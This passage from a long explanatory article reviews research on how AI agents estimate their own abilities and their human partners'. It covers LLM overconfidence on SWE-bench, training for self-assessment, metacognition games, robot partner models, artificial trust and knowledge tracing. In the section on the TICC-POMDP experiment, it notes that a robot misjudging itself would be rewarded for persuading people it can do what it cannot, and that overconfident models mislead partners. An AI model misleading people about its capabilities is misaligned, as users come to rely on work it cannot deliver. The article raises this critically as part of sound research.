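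Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the problem was that the estimates were inaccurate. For example, a model that forecasts a 0.9 chance of success has good reason to accept the contract, even if its real chance is 0.5.

This is a weaker finding than it may sound. One of their two tests of rationality was that utility should rise with money, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1. It can be rearranged as

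u(w) − u(w−1) = p/(1−p) × [u(w+1) − u(w)]

so if one extra dollar has positive value, all of them do. The real evidence is that the models kept to their cut-offs. They also stated each forecast immediately before the decision, in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the figure they had just written. Without that prompt, a model might choose on some other basis. And a cut-off of 0.7 need not show a dislike of losses. A model that treated its own forecasts as too high would also demand more than 0.5 before accepting.

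### Forecasts during a task

Longer tasks give a model more evidence for predicting its success, since it can see whether its early steps worked. Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a reported problem in existing software. The models could issue up to 70 commands per task. They estimated their chance of success after each command and again after submitting their work.

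Most models' forecasts didn't improve as the models worked, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start. The models that reasoned privately before each step did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

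The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated these tasks from the rest. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until the two groups were harder to tell apart than at the beginning. Discrimination improved again in several Sonnet models when they were asked to review the work they had submitted. Such a review could catch an agent's failure before its human partner relies on the work, but too late to save the effort.

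Some of these apparent failures may have been correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If a model forecast a high chance of success on one of these tasks and solved it, but the tests rejected its solution, the forecast counted as overconfident and lowered the model's AUROC. The true figures may therefore be somewhat better than those Barkan and colleagues report. The audit doesn't affect their other two experiments, which used different tasks.

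*Last Step Matters* (2026) also finds overconfidence in agents working on long tasks. Halfway through, the average forecast chance of success was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, the average forecast had fallen to 65%. Unlike the Sonnet models' confidence, it had moved closer to the success rate, but it was still more than twice as high.

The paper also gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean forecast and success rate across groups of similar forecasts. At the end of the task it was 34 percentage points, the same as the overall gap between 65% and 31%. The two figures can match only if no group was underconfident, because an underconfident group would have offset some of the overconfidence in the overall figure. Lowering all the forecasts would reduce the calibration error but would not improve discrimination.

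### A comparison with people

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a wide range of tests to measure what they call awareness in 18 models. In the Knowledge Boundary test, a model answers a difficult question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if its answer was right and it says yes, or if its answer was wrong and it says no. Because the model has already answered, the test doesn't measure its confidence before it tries a question.

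The scoring also rewards low confidence on hard questions. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and always answers no scores 90%. A model that gets half of them right and judges itself correctly four times out of five is much more useful but scores 80%. A separate test, Meta-Evaluation, asks for a percentage and scores it by expected calibration error. Agent A, which gave every label 0.6, would get a perfect score. A good result on either test therefore doesn't show that a model can predict which questions it will get wrong.

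Li and colleagues also tested 36 people (engineers, PhD students and high-school students) on a subset of 153 questions. Across all the abilities, the engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. Most models scored well below people in metacognition and self-awareness. However, the self-awareness score in this comparison combined the Knowledge Boundary test with a test of recognising one's own writing, on which the researchers credited people with 100% after a pilot. Part of the human lead therefore doesn't measure whether people know what they can do.

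### Training a model to judge itself

If models judge their own abilities poorly, training may help. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six fairly small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

To find out which problems a model could solve, the researchers had it try each one five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. The science questions required three correct attempts because they were multiple choice, which makes a lucky guess more likely. The maths standard is generous. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five right, so it would usually get many of the problems labelled "solve" wrong on a single try.

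They compared two ways of teaching a model to predict these labels. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a target text, which is either the label alone or the label preceded by an explanation written by the model itself or a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, and receives a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

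#### How training can change the ability it measures

The same network judges the problem and solves it, so training it to judge can damage its ability to solve. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 problems and learns to reproduce all 100 labels perfectly. If the training leaves it able to solve only 8 problems, at least 72 of its 80 decisions to solve are now wrong, because the labels describe what the model could do before the training.

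Something close to this happened with label-only training. On average, the models kept only 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. One 8-billion-parameter model kept 89% in maths, while a 7-billion-parameter model from another family kept only 2%. Supervised training with explanations did less harm, and the models trained with reinforcement learning kept 100.8% in maths and 102.0% in science.

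Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model's abilities again after training and scored its decisions against the new results. Their main measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to the two choices, solving and delegating. For each choice, it combines how often the model was right when it made that choice with how often it made that choice when it should have. A model that can solve 80% of problems and always chooses to solve scores 0.89 for solving and 0 for delegating, an average of 0.44.

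The table compares reinforcement learning with the best result from any form of supervised training.

| Model | Maths: best supervised | Maths: reinforcement | Science: best supervised | Science: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
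| OLMo2-7B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best judgements in maths for every model. In science, it tied with supervised training on two models and did worse on the largest Qwen model. Its lead in maths was also small for the two larger Qwen models, so it may not give better judgements in much larger models. It still preserved the models' abilities, whereas the supervised methods that matched or beat it in science reduced those models' performance by 5% to 12%.

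A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still misjudge which ones it can solve. One supervised model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right. Attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. The same model trained by reinforcement made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

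Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the two smallest Qwen models unchanged and training a separate predictor, like the robots' failure monitors. This preserved the models' maths ability, but the predictor scored about 0.70, against about 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same comparison. Another option is to have an untrained model answer five times and check whether its answers agree. This scored 0.78 on maths with Qwen3-4B, close to the trained model's 0.80, but it needs five attempts at each problem before it gives an estimate.

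The training also carried over to new kinds of task. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B chose to attempt all 722 programming problems, and its macro F1 was 0.36. After training on maths alone, its macro F1 was 0.64. It still chose to attempt 83% of the problems, although it could solve only 58% on a single try.

### Internal signals and hard-looking questions

A model might give a low forecast because of something in its own processing, such as several possible answers with none clearly more likely than the rest. Or it might have learned from its training text what hard questions look like, and give lower forecasts for long questions full of obscure names. Either method can produce an AUROC well above 0.5.

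The contract experiment can't distinguish a model's knowledge of its own abilities from knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models in general. All the models had solved each task or all had failed it, so a model with only the general knowledge could have made the maximum profit.

#### Games that avoid asking for confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, looked for an internal signal of confidence without asking models how confident they were, because their training data contains many human descriptions of doubt that they can imitate. The method came from experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure.

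In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise the number of questions its team gets right by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. A practice round first shows the model how often the teammate is correct. Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of science and factual questions, after recording which questions each model got right on its own. A model that recognises its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it had got wrong more often than those it had got right.

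A model might also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between a model's earlier success and its choice to answer, controlling for subject, question length and the difficulty ratings that came with some questions. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

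Many models still showed a significant correlation, but the highest was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in their choices. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions, though newer ones generally did better.

Success on a single earlier attempt is a crude measure of uncertainty, because a model can guess right or be confidently wrong. For models that reveal the probabilities behind their answers, Ackerman instead used entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across the options. Entropy is low if a model gives one option 97%, and highest if it gives all four options 25%. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that some models respond to an internal signal. That signal seems to be a weak guide to being right, since the probability a model gave its top answer predicted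 whether that answer was correct with an AUROC between 0.5, which is chance, and 0.75.

Some errors in the game had nothing to do with either kind of cue. A few models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had answered every practice question correctly. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Ackerman's interim report on the experiments, describes others that delegated far too often. They behaved much the same in a version with no teammate, where they could pass instead, so their view of the teammate probably wasn't the cause. They seem to have set the wrong threshold for answering.

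A second game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. In the Second Chance Game, the prompt tells a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. The model can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would have said. Since any change of wording makes models change some answers, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the previous answer had been "lost in transmission". A model that changed 20% of its answers in that version and 40% in the game would have achieved a quarter of the possible 80-point increase.

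Several newer models improved modestly. But a model could also change more answers by choosing at random or by adding noise to its choice. Ackerman (2026), in a conference summary of the work, reports that only three models, all from OpenAI, showed a pattern on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain. One was GPT-4.1, which the interim report had found surprisingly weak in the Delegate Game, so a model's ability to predict its answer seems to be separate from its ability to judge whether that answer will be right.

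One important gap in the Delegate Game's controls is that Ackerman estimated how difficult the questions were for people, and a question that is hard for most people can be easy for most language models, or the reverse. If models have learned which questions language models tend to get wrong, that knowledge would still show up as an internal signal.

#### Comparing one model with another

Comparing models can close this gap. Suppose models X and Y each solve 60 of 100 problems, and 40 of these are the same. That leaves 20 that only X can solve and 20 that only Y can solve. If X's forecasts reflect only how hard a problem looks, they should be equally high for both groups. They should be higher for the problems only X can solve if X has information about its own abilities.

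In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) made a similar comparison of 20 models on six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed when they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The reasoning models were trying to solve the maths problems before stating their confidence, which is why maths seemed to be an exception. Moran and Whiting found no significant sign, in any subject, that a model's stated confidence reflected its own particular abilities.

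Yang and colleagues got a different result with their trained models. They used 32 attempts to estimate how often each Qwen model could solve each of the 722 programming problems, and did the same for OLMoE, an unrelated model. The Qwen models' delegation decisions had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates, controlling for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for their own. The Qwen models also did better than a rule that delegated the same number of problems by choosing those OLMoE solved least often.

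Both findings can be true. Moran and Whiting examined the confidence that models state, while Yang and colleagues trained models on the results of the models' own attempts. That training may have given the models information about themselves that they otherwise lack, or taught them to use information they already had. However, the correlations are modest, and the only comparison model, OLMoE, comes from a different family, so a Qwen model that had learned what is hard for Qwen models in general would also have passed this test. Comparing each model with a close relative of similar ability would be a stricter test.

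*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines a within-task AUROC for forecasts made during a task. An agent attempts the same task several times, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others, and the score measures how often its confidence was higher in a successful attempt than in a failed one. Since the task is the same each time, its difficulty can't affect the result. Confidence may also drift as the agent works, so a stricter version compares only forecasts from the same step. Neither version can assess forecasts made before the first step, when the agent has nothing to distinguish one attempt from the next.

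An internal signal can also track something other than accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes models trained to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, their confidence followed their accuracy. On less familiar questions, it more closely followed their consistency, meaning how reliably they gave the same answer when asked again. Consistent answers are often correct, but the pharmacy robot could misread a certain doctor's 7 as a 1 every time.

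A robot deciding which labels to double-check may only need to recognise the hard ones. It can't use a general sense of difficulty to decide which labels to give to Ana, because a smudge that makes a label hard for the robot may make it just as hard for her. The labels worth passing on are those she is more likely to read correctly than the robot is.

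## How can an agent learn what a human partner can do?

Ana has read eight handwritten labels correctly and one incorrectly. The robot started from Beta(1,1), so its distribution for her capability is now Beta(9,2), with a mean of 0.82. Suppose three more labels reached her tray and she left them unread. If the robot counts these as failures, the distribution becomes Beta(9,5) and the mean falls to 0.64, which is low enough to stop the robot asking her for help.

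Ana may have been unable to read the three labels, which would be evidence about her capability. She may have been able to read them but unwilling to interrupt a phone call, or she may have had a goal that didn't involve them, such as finishing an urgent order for the children's ward. The robot doesn't have this problem with its own record, because it knows which tasks it attempted and what it was trying to do.

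Ignoring the unread labels can also mislead the robot. If Ana read the nine neatest labels and left the three worst, 0.82 is too high for the kind of label the robot is likely to bring her. If the robot doesn't know why she left them, it can only put limits on the estimate. The mean is 0.64 if she would have misread all three, and 0.86, from Beta(12,2), if she would have read all three correctly.

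The reason Ana left a label also affects what the robot should do next. If she was busy, it can ask again in ten minutes, but if she can't read that doctor's writing, it should find somebody else. A single estimate of 0.64 doesn't distinguish these cases, but two separate records might. One would contain only her attempts, which give an estimate of 0.82. The other would record how often she takes on a label she can read. If she could have read all 12, the nine she took on give Beta(10,4) and a willingness of 0.71. But the robot has to know why she left a label before it can decide which record to put it in.

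### Learning a person's goal and abilities together

An agent that misjudges what a person can do may also misjudge what she wants. Suppose a robot is helping a woman collect items from a shopping list that it can't see, and for three turns she hasn't picked up the cleaning fluid. If the robot assumes that she can pick up anything, it might expect her to leave the fluid that long only one time in eight if it were on her list. Starting from even odds that she wants the fluid, the robot would lower that chance to 11%. If it instead allows a 50% chance that she can't pick the fluid up, it would lower the chance that she wants it only to 36%.

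*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents an early model that estimates a person's goal and abilities together. In the model's name, TICC-POMDP, TICC stands for trust, intent, capability and calibration, and POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. It resembles the doughnut truck's planning model, except that the robot can't observe everything that matters, so it plans with probabilities for the hidden parts.

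The model separates what an agent can do from how the world works:

P(next situation | situation, action) = Σ P(next situation | situation, outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum covers two outcomes, success and failure. The first factor describes the physics of the task, such as a cup ending up in the bag if the robot grips it successfully. The second describes the agent's capability. Because the two are separate, a robot that meets a new partner only has to learn that partner's capabilities, and it can reuse what it knows about an old partner in a new room.

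In this form, the chance of success depends only on the action. Ana's reading in a quiet hour would have the same chance of success as her reading at the end of a double shift, unless the designers listed them as different actions. Lee and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple and note that it isn't strictly necessary.

The robot keeps probabilities for three things it can't see: the person's goal, her capability at each action, and her beliefs about the robot's capabilities. It estimates her capability by counting her successes and failures, as in the Beta update. It represents her beliefs as counts too, assuming that she watches its attempts and updates her opinion as a statistician would. The goal changes from one round to the next, but the counts carry over.

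#### Correcting the person's beliefs

People who don't know what a robot can do may leave it jobs it will fail at. Lee and colleagues therefore give the robot an extra reward at every step for how closely its estimate of the person's beliefs matches its real capabilities. For each outcome, success or failure, the reward takes the smaller of the believed and real probabilities, then adds the two results. Suppose the robot can never pick up sweets, but the person's belief is equivalent to having seen four successes and one failure, or a 0.8 chance of success. The reward is min(0.8, 0) + min(0.2, 1) = 0.2. If the person then sees three failures, the counts become four and four, so the believed chance of success falls to 0.5 and the reward rises to 0.5.

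The robot can earn this reward by failing on purpose. It hovers its hand over the sweets to show that it can't pick them up. This uses a turn but may save several later. The person can likewise indicate that she wants an item but can't take it.

Her signal helps with the problem of the unread labels. The counts change only when the robot sees an attempt and its result, so an item she leaves alone doesn't change them. When she signals, the robot can record a failure and infer that the item is on her list. In the pharmacy, a button marked "can't read this" would serve the same purpose, provided Ana remembered to press it.

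#### The experiment

In simulations, a robot using this model learned its partner's abilities and earned more than one that inferred the goal but had no model of capability. Lee and colleagues then tested both kinds of robot with people. A participant and a one-armed Fetch robot took turns picking items from a table to fill a list of eight or nine items that only the participant could see. Each had six turns. The participant could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Half the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light, so participants had a 50% chance of picking a good one. The robot had an 80% chance. Each participant played five rounds.

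The researchers recruited 28 people, 14 for each robot, and excluded four who failed a consistency check. Over the last three rounds, the robot with the capability model earned significantly higher average rewards (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002). Among individual rounds, the difference was significant only in the fourth (p = 0.009). That robot also earned more in the third and fifth rounds, but not significantly more (p = 0.12 and p = 0.10).

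After the final round, participants who had worked with this robot also reported more trust in it (t(21) = 2.22, p = 0.037). Three other survey items showed no significant difference: whether the robot trusted the participant, understood what the participant could do, and could infer the participant's intentions.

The evidence for better performance is fairly good for such a small study, but the evidence on trust is weaker. Lee and colleagues corrected the reward results for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold for significance to 0.0125. They also asked four survey questions, and the trust result would not have passed the same correction. The four excluded people had said the robot was worse than them at picking up the bottle of cleaning fluid, which they themselves couldn't pick up at all. This is the kind of false belief the robot was supposed to correct, so leaving these people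 out may make the participants' beliefs look more accurate than they were.

The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the robot knowing more about its partner from the benefit of the partner knowing more about the robot. One of the two robots learned about its partner and was rewarded for teaching its partner about itself, and the other had neither feature.

The robot did not learn its own capabilities. The model included them as known, which was reasonable here because the experimenters had set them. But if the robot had wrongly believed that it could pick up sweets, it would have been rewarded for persuading the person that it could. An overconfident language model would likewise teach its partners to expect too much of it.

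### Inferring inability from what people leave undone

People don't always signal what they can't do. A household robot might notice only that its new partner always leaves the bulky objects to it, or never goes into a certain room. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that this behaviour could be a sensible division of labour or a sign that the partner can't do those jobs. Their method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), looks for the set of abilities that best explains how the whole task went.

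After watching a task, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It guesses a set of abilities for its partner at random, such as "can pick things up in the kitchen but can't go into the study".
2. It works out how a team with those abilities would do the task, and simulates the result.
3. It compares the simulation with what happened, and keeps the guess if the two are similar enough.
4. After 500 guesses, it looks at the ones it kept. If more than half of them include an ability, it concludes that the partner has it.

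The robot uses these conclusions to plan the next task, then adds new guesses to the old ones. Suppose it keeps 40 guesses and only six of them let the partner pick things up in the bedroom. The robot then plans to handle the bedroom itself, because the share is only 0.15. This share is its estimate of the chance that its partner can do the job at all, not how often she would succeed. CE-CM treats every ability as all or nothing, so it can't represent a partner like Ana, who reads most labels but not all.

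Tisnikar and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated flat with 20 possible abilities. One simulated partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Another could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. After five tasks, the robot's model of each partner had almost no errors. The share of actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 5% with the less capable partner and below 30% with the more capable one. Some corrections remained partly because the robot and its partner still sometimes chose a different order for the same jobs.

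The comparison robot was cautious and assumed its partner could do only what it had seen her do. It learned more slowly because it couldn't distinguish a partner who hadn't yet needed to enter the study from one who couldn't enter it.

The method worked well in the flat because the robot knew what its partner wanted. Handling a plate carried a penalty of 1 point for the partner and 4 for the robot, so a partner who left a plate for the robot probably couldn't handle it. Handling a blanket carried a penalty of 1 point for either of them, so leaving it to the robot was much weaker evidence that the partner couldn't handle it. The robot also knew the goal of each task, so the researchers had already ruled out most other reasons for leaving a job undone. They also assumed that the partner knew its own and the robot's abilities and would correct the robot when its plan didn't fit them.

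#### When people don't follow the best plan

Tisnikar and colleagues then used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a partner might lack any of ten abilities. Even with simulated partners who planned well, about a fifth of the robot's conclusions about what they could do were wrong after five tasks. The robot gave its partners fewer impossible jobs than before, but with two of the three kinds of partner, it had to be corrected about as often as at the start. This is because there are often several equally good ways to make a salad, and knowing what partners can do doesn't determine which one they will choose.

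Human players vary more. A player who can do everything might chop the onion before fetching a plate, while the robot's simulation fetches the plate first. If the two sequences differ too much, the robot discards a correct guess about the player's abilities. The researchers recorded 15 people playing 15 games each, with certain actions forbidden. CE-CM typically kept fewer than ten guesses per task, and often it couldn't update its estimate.

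The second version, CE-CM-Div, simulates up to 50 different ways of doing the task for each guess and keeps the guess if any of them resembles what the player did. After five tasks, it had kept between 120 and 175 guesses. The table gives each version's error, which appears to be the share of the ten abilities that it got wrong. The last column gives the error a robot would make if it assumed that every player can do everything. This error is worked out from the list of forbidden actions and is not a result from the study.

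| The player was not allowed to... | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assuming full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 or 0.40 |
| handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The middle row has two possible values because a player who can't cut may or may not also count as unable to use the two knives.

Simulating many strategies reduced the errors by roughly 40 to 50%, but if the table's reading of the error is right, the improved method was still only about as accurate as assuming that everybody can do everything. Its mistakes may be more useful, since a robot that assumes full ability never notices that anyone needs help. Allowing more strategies also makes it harder to rule out a wrong guess about what a person can do, because each guess can then explain more kinds of behaviour. The estimates were best with a moderate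 amount of variety.

The comparison used recordings, so the robot's conclusions didn't affect any player. The experimenters also knew each player's limits because they had imposed them. A player who has just read on the screen that tomatoes are forbidden may behave differently from someone with a bad shoulder, who has had years to find ways around it.

### Competence and willingness as separate beliefs

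Researchers who study *artificial trust* try to estimate both parts of the partner model. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) separate the agent's beliefs about a partner's competence from its beliefs about their willingness. An agent can't observe either quality directly, so they look for visible behaviour that might indicate it. They start from a standard account in organisational psychology, in which trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts you) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Ability is relevant to competence, and all three are relevant to willingness.

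In one experiment, 54 people collected products in a simulated online supermarket for ten minutes. Two simple software agents, X and Z, each asked for a product, and the participant chose which to help. Participants could then deliver the product, give up, or falsely claim to have delivered it. A false claim earned the participant the same personal score as a real delivery, but the team lost points. To vary participants' behaviour, the researchers told some that X was a friend, told others to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score, and gave others a view of every product in the shop.

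The table shows how some of the cues correlated with two results: the share of X's requests that a participant fulfilled, which is closer to a measure of willingness, and the number fulfilled in ten minutes, which is closer to a measure of competence.

| Cue | Share of X's requests fulfilled | Number of X's requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken per task | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Speed of movement | 0.2 | 0.7 |
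| Share of all deliveries that went to X | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Honesty about deliveries | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Seeing tasks through | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests because, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge, they follow largely from how the measures are defined. Somebody who takes less time over each task will complete more of them in ten minutes. Helping X also meant turning down Z's request at the time, so a person who made most of her deliveries to X was almost bound to fulfil a large share of X's requests. The correlations with honesty are small and uncertain, and the study found no relationship for seeing tasks through because hardly anyone gave up.

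Of the 50 participants asked about their goals, 39 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half said they had chosen products that were close by or had easy icons. Only two said they had set out to help X in particular. The researchers concluded that people had mostly weighed effort against reward, and that an agent might better predict what they are willing to do by learning what they find effortful than by judging their character. For example, the robot might learn that Ana takes labels when they arrive at her desk and leaves them when she would have to walk to the far counter.

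The experiment couldn't show whether an agent can tell inability from unwillingness, because the task was so easy that the researchers treated every failure as a lie or a decision to give up. They suggest a harder task in which people can also fail because they lack the ability, and in which an agent can distinguish lying, giving up and inability.

#### Asking the person

A simpler method is to ask teammates directly about their competence and willingness, as Centeio Jorge (2026) suggests in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*. She tested part of this idea with 72 people in a simulated search and rescue mission. After a trial run, participants rated how willing they were to rescue victims who were near, far away, on dry ground or in water. One virtual robot divided the work according to these ratings, and another used the same division for everyone.

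When participants could change the robot's plan, they made an average of 0.37 changes if the robot used their ratings and 1.20 if it didn't. Among the 64 people whose ratings varied from task to task, 56% preferred the robot that used their ratings and 25% preferred the other, but trust in the two robots didn't differ significantly.

Four ratings were therefore enough to produce a plan that people mostly left unchanged. But willingness was unusually easy to predict in this study, because the researcher had made movement in water slow, added a beeping noise, and told participants to imagine that they disliked it. Ana's willingness to read a label may be harder to predict. It may depend on who is on the phone, and a rating she gave on Monday might be wrong by Tuesday.

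Asking about competence may work less well. In the supermarket study, people's ratings of their own ability correlated only weakly with how fast they moved (about 0.2) and how long they took over each task (about −0.2). They had never seen anyone else do the job, so they had little to compare themselves with. The robot would do better to learn Ana's competence from her results and ask her about her willingness.

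Asking Ana can also reveal problems that have nothing to do with her. She might be able and willing to read the labels but locked out of the room they are in. Centeio Jorge's framework for planning teamwork puts such problems in a third category, external factors, which includes permissions and physical obstacles.

### Judging skill from conversation

A language model in an office can usually read what people write, but it seldom has access to whether they succeed at their work. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) tested whether written messages are enough to estimate what people know, using 27,188 messages that 43 people wrote on Slack over about seven and a half years. Seven language models picked out the technical terms in each person's messages and estimated how much the person knew about each subject. Then 27 of those people rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100.

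The estimates from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from the self-ratings by an average of 21 points, and the worst model's differed by 33. If the self-ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 100, always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. Models did poorly on people who had written very little, but beyond a minimum, more messages didn't reliably help. Self-ratings are also an imperfect standard, as the supermarket experiment showed, so some of the error may be in the ratings themselves. These profiles are too rough for deciding who should do a particular job.

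How expert a partner sounds in writing may be a poor guide to what they can do. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) describes a software assistant whose instructions tell a language model to look for fluency, metaphors, well-organised information and mentions of past experience. The instructions cite research in which readers rated messages as more expert when they contained fewer anxious words and more negations. Such a test would underrate a nervous expert and overrate a confident beginner.

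A user can also sound more expert than they are. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) gives the example of someone who copies a jargon-filled question from the web without understanding it. In its tests, language models often judged the same user differently from one run to the next. Taking the most common of several answers made the judgements more consistent, but the paper attributes this to the voting rather than to a better understanding of what the user knew. It also found that a general estimate of a person's expertise typically fails to predict whether they understand a specific question. The paper therefore proposes an assistant that first asks the user a question to check their understanding.

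When models misjudge a user's expertise, they seem to overestimate it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. In 57.4% of them, the reply assumed more expertise than the user had shown, and in 4.2% it assumed less. An automatic classifier rated both the user's expertise and the level of the reply from the same conversation, so these figures don't measure what the users could do. *ExPerT* (2026) sorts users into five levels from novice to expert, and its instructions include strict safeguards against overestimating them.

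#### What tutors can see

Tutoring programs have better evidence because they can mark students' answers. Estimating a student's skills from these answers is called knowledge tracing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutors built on language models, traces the classic method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, to work by Corbett and Anderson in 1994. This method treats each skill as either mastered or not, and tracks the probability that the student has mastered it.

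The method allows for slips, where a student who has the skill gets a question wrong, and for lucky guesses. Suppose the chance of a slip is 0.1, the chance of a lucky guess is 0.2, and the program starts with a 0.5 chance that the student has mastered fractions. If she gets a question wrong, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

The program then accounts for the chance that she learned the skill from the question. If that chance is 0.15, the probability of mastery rises to 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.15, or about 0.24. A plain Beta count doesn't account for learning unless the robot gives older results less weight.

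Language models can apply the same idea to conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes systems in which a model identifies the skills involved in each exchange and estimates whether the student's reply was correct. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) also accounts for the difficulty of each question, so a wrong answer to a hard one counts for less.

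One such system predicts whether a student's next answer will be right. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for it on MathDial, a collection of maths tutoring conversations. This is a little better than the imaginary agent C's 0.71, and the system predicts success at a task, which the Slack and Copilot studies did not measure. However, a language model played the students in MathDial, so the score may not carry over to real students.

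If there is a good record of a person's answers, a language model may not be the best tool for interpreting it. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) found that specialised knowledge-tracing models predict students' responses better than language models do. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) makes a similar comparison using school maths records and also argues that language models alone are not enough. An office assistant could use a small knowledge-tracing model to estimate what its user can do, and collect results for that model through conversation, for example by asking whether the formula the user wrote yesterday worked.

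## When should the agent ask for help?

Once the pharmacy robot has estimated its own chance of reading a label correctly and Ana's, it can work out whether to ask her. A correct reading earns 10 points and an error loses 20, so a reader who succeeds with probability p earns on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

The robot's estimate for itself is 0.58, which makes reading the label alone worth about −2.5 points. Its estimate for Ana is 0.82, which makes her reading worth about 4.5 points. Interrupting her subtracts 3 points, so asking is worth about 1.5. Leaving the label unread is worth 0, so the robot should ask.

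Asking beats reading alone when

30 × (Ana's probability) − 20 − 3 > 30 × (robot's probability) − 20

which simplifies to

Ana's probability − robot's probability > 3/30

In general, an agent should ask for help when its partner's probability of success exceeds its own by more than a minimum margin. That margin is the penalty for asking divided by the difference in value between success and error. Here it is 0.10, so the robot should read a label alone only if it estimates its own probability of success at above about 0.72. The margin shrinks as errors become more serious. If a wrong drug lost 200 points, the margin would be 3/210, or about 0.014, and the robot should ask even if Ana were only slightly more likely to read the label correctly.

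A modest error in either estimate can change the decision. If the robot overrated itself by 0.15, as many language models do, it would read the label alone, expecting to earn about 2 points but actually losing 2.5. If it counted Ana's three unread labels as failures, it would rate her at 0.64, only 0.06 above itself. Asking her and reading alone would then both look worse than doing nothing, so it would leave every label unread.

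The rule also assumes that Ana agrees to help. If she refuses, the robot has interrupted her for nothing. Suppose the robot leaves the label unread whenever she refuses. Asking is then worth her willingness × 4.5 − 3 points, which is positive only if her willingness is above 0.66. At 0.71, the figure from the labels in her tray, asking would be worth only about 0.2 points.

### An agent that always asks learns nothing about itself

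A robot that follows the rule asks Ana about every label, so it never tries to read one itself, and its estimate stays at 0.58 even if somebody fits a better camera. Six correct readings in a row would raise the estimate to just above 0.72, and the robot would start reading labels alone. Even with the current camera, its record of six right and four wrong leaves a 17% chance that its true rate is already above 0.72.

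The same can happen to its estimate of Ana. If the robot has rated her at 0.64, eight correct readings in a row would make her worth asking again, but the robot won't see them unless she reads labels without being asked.

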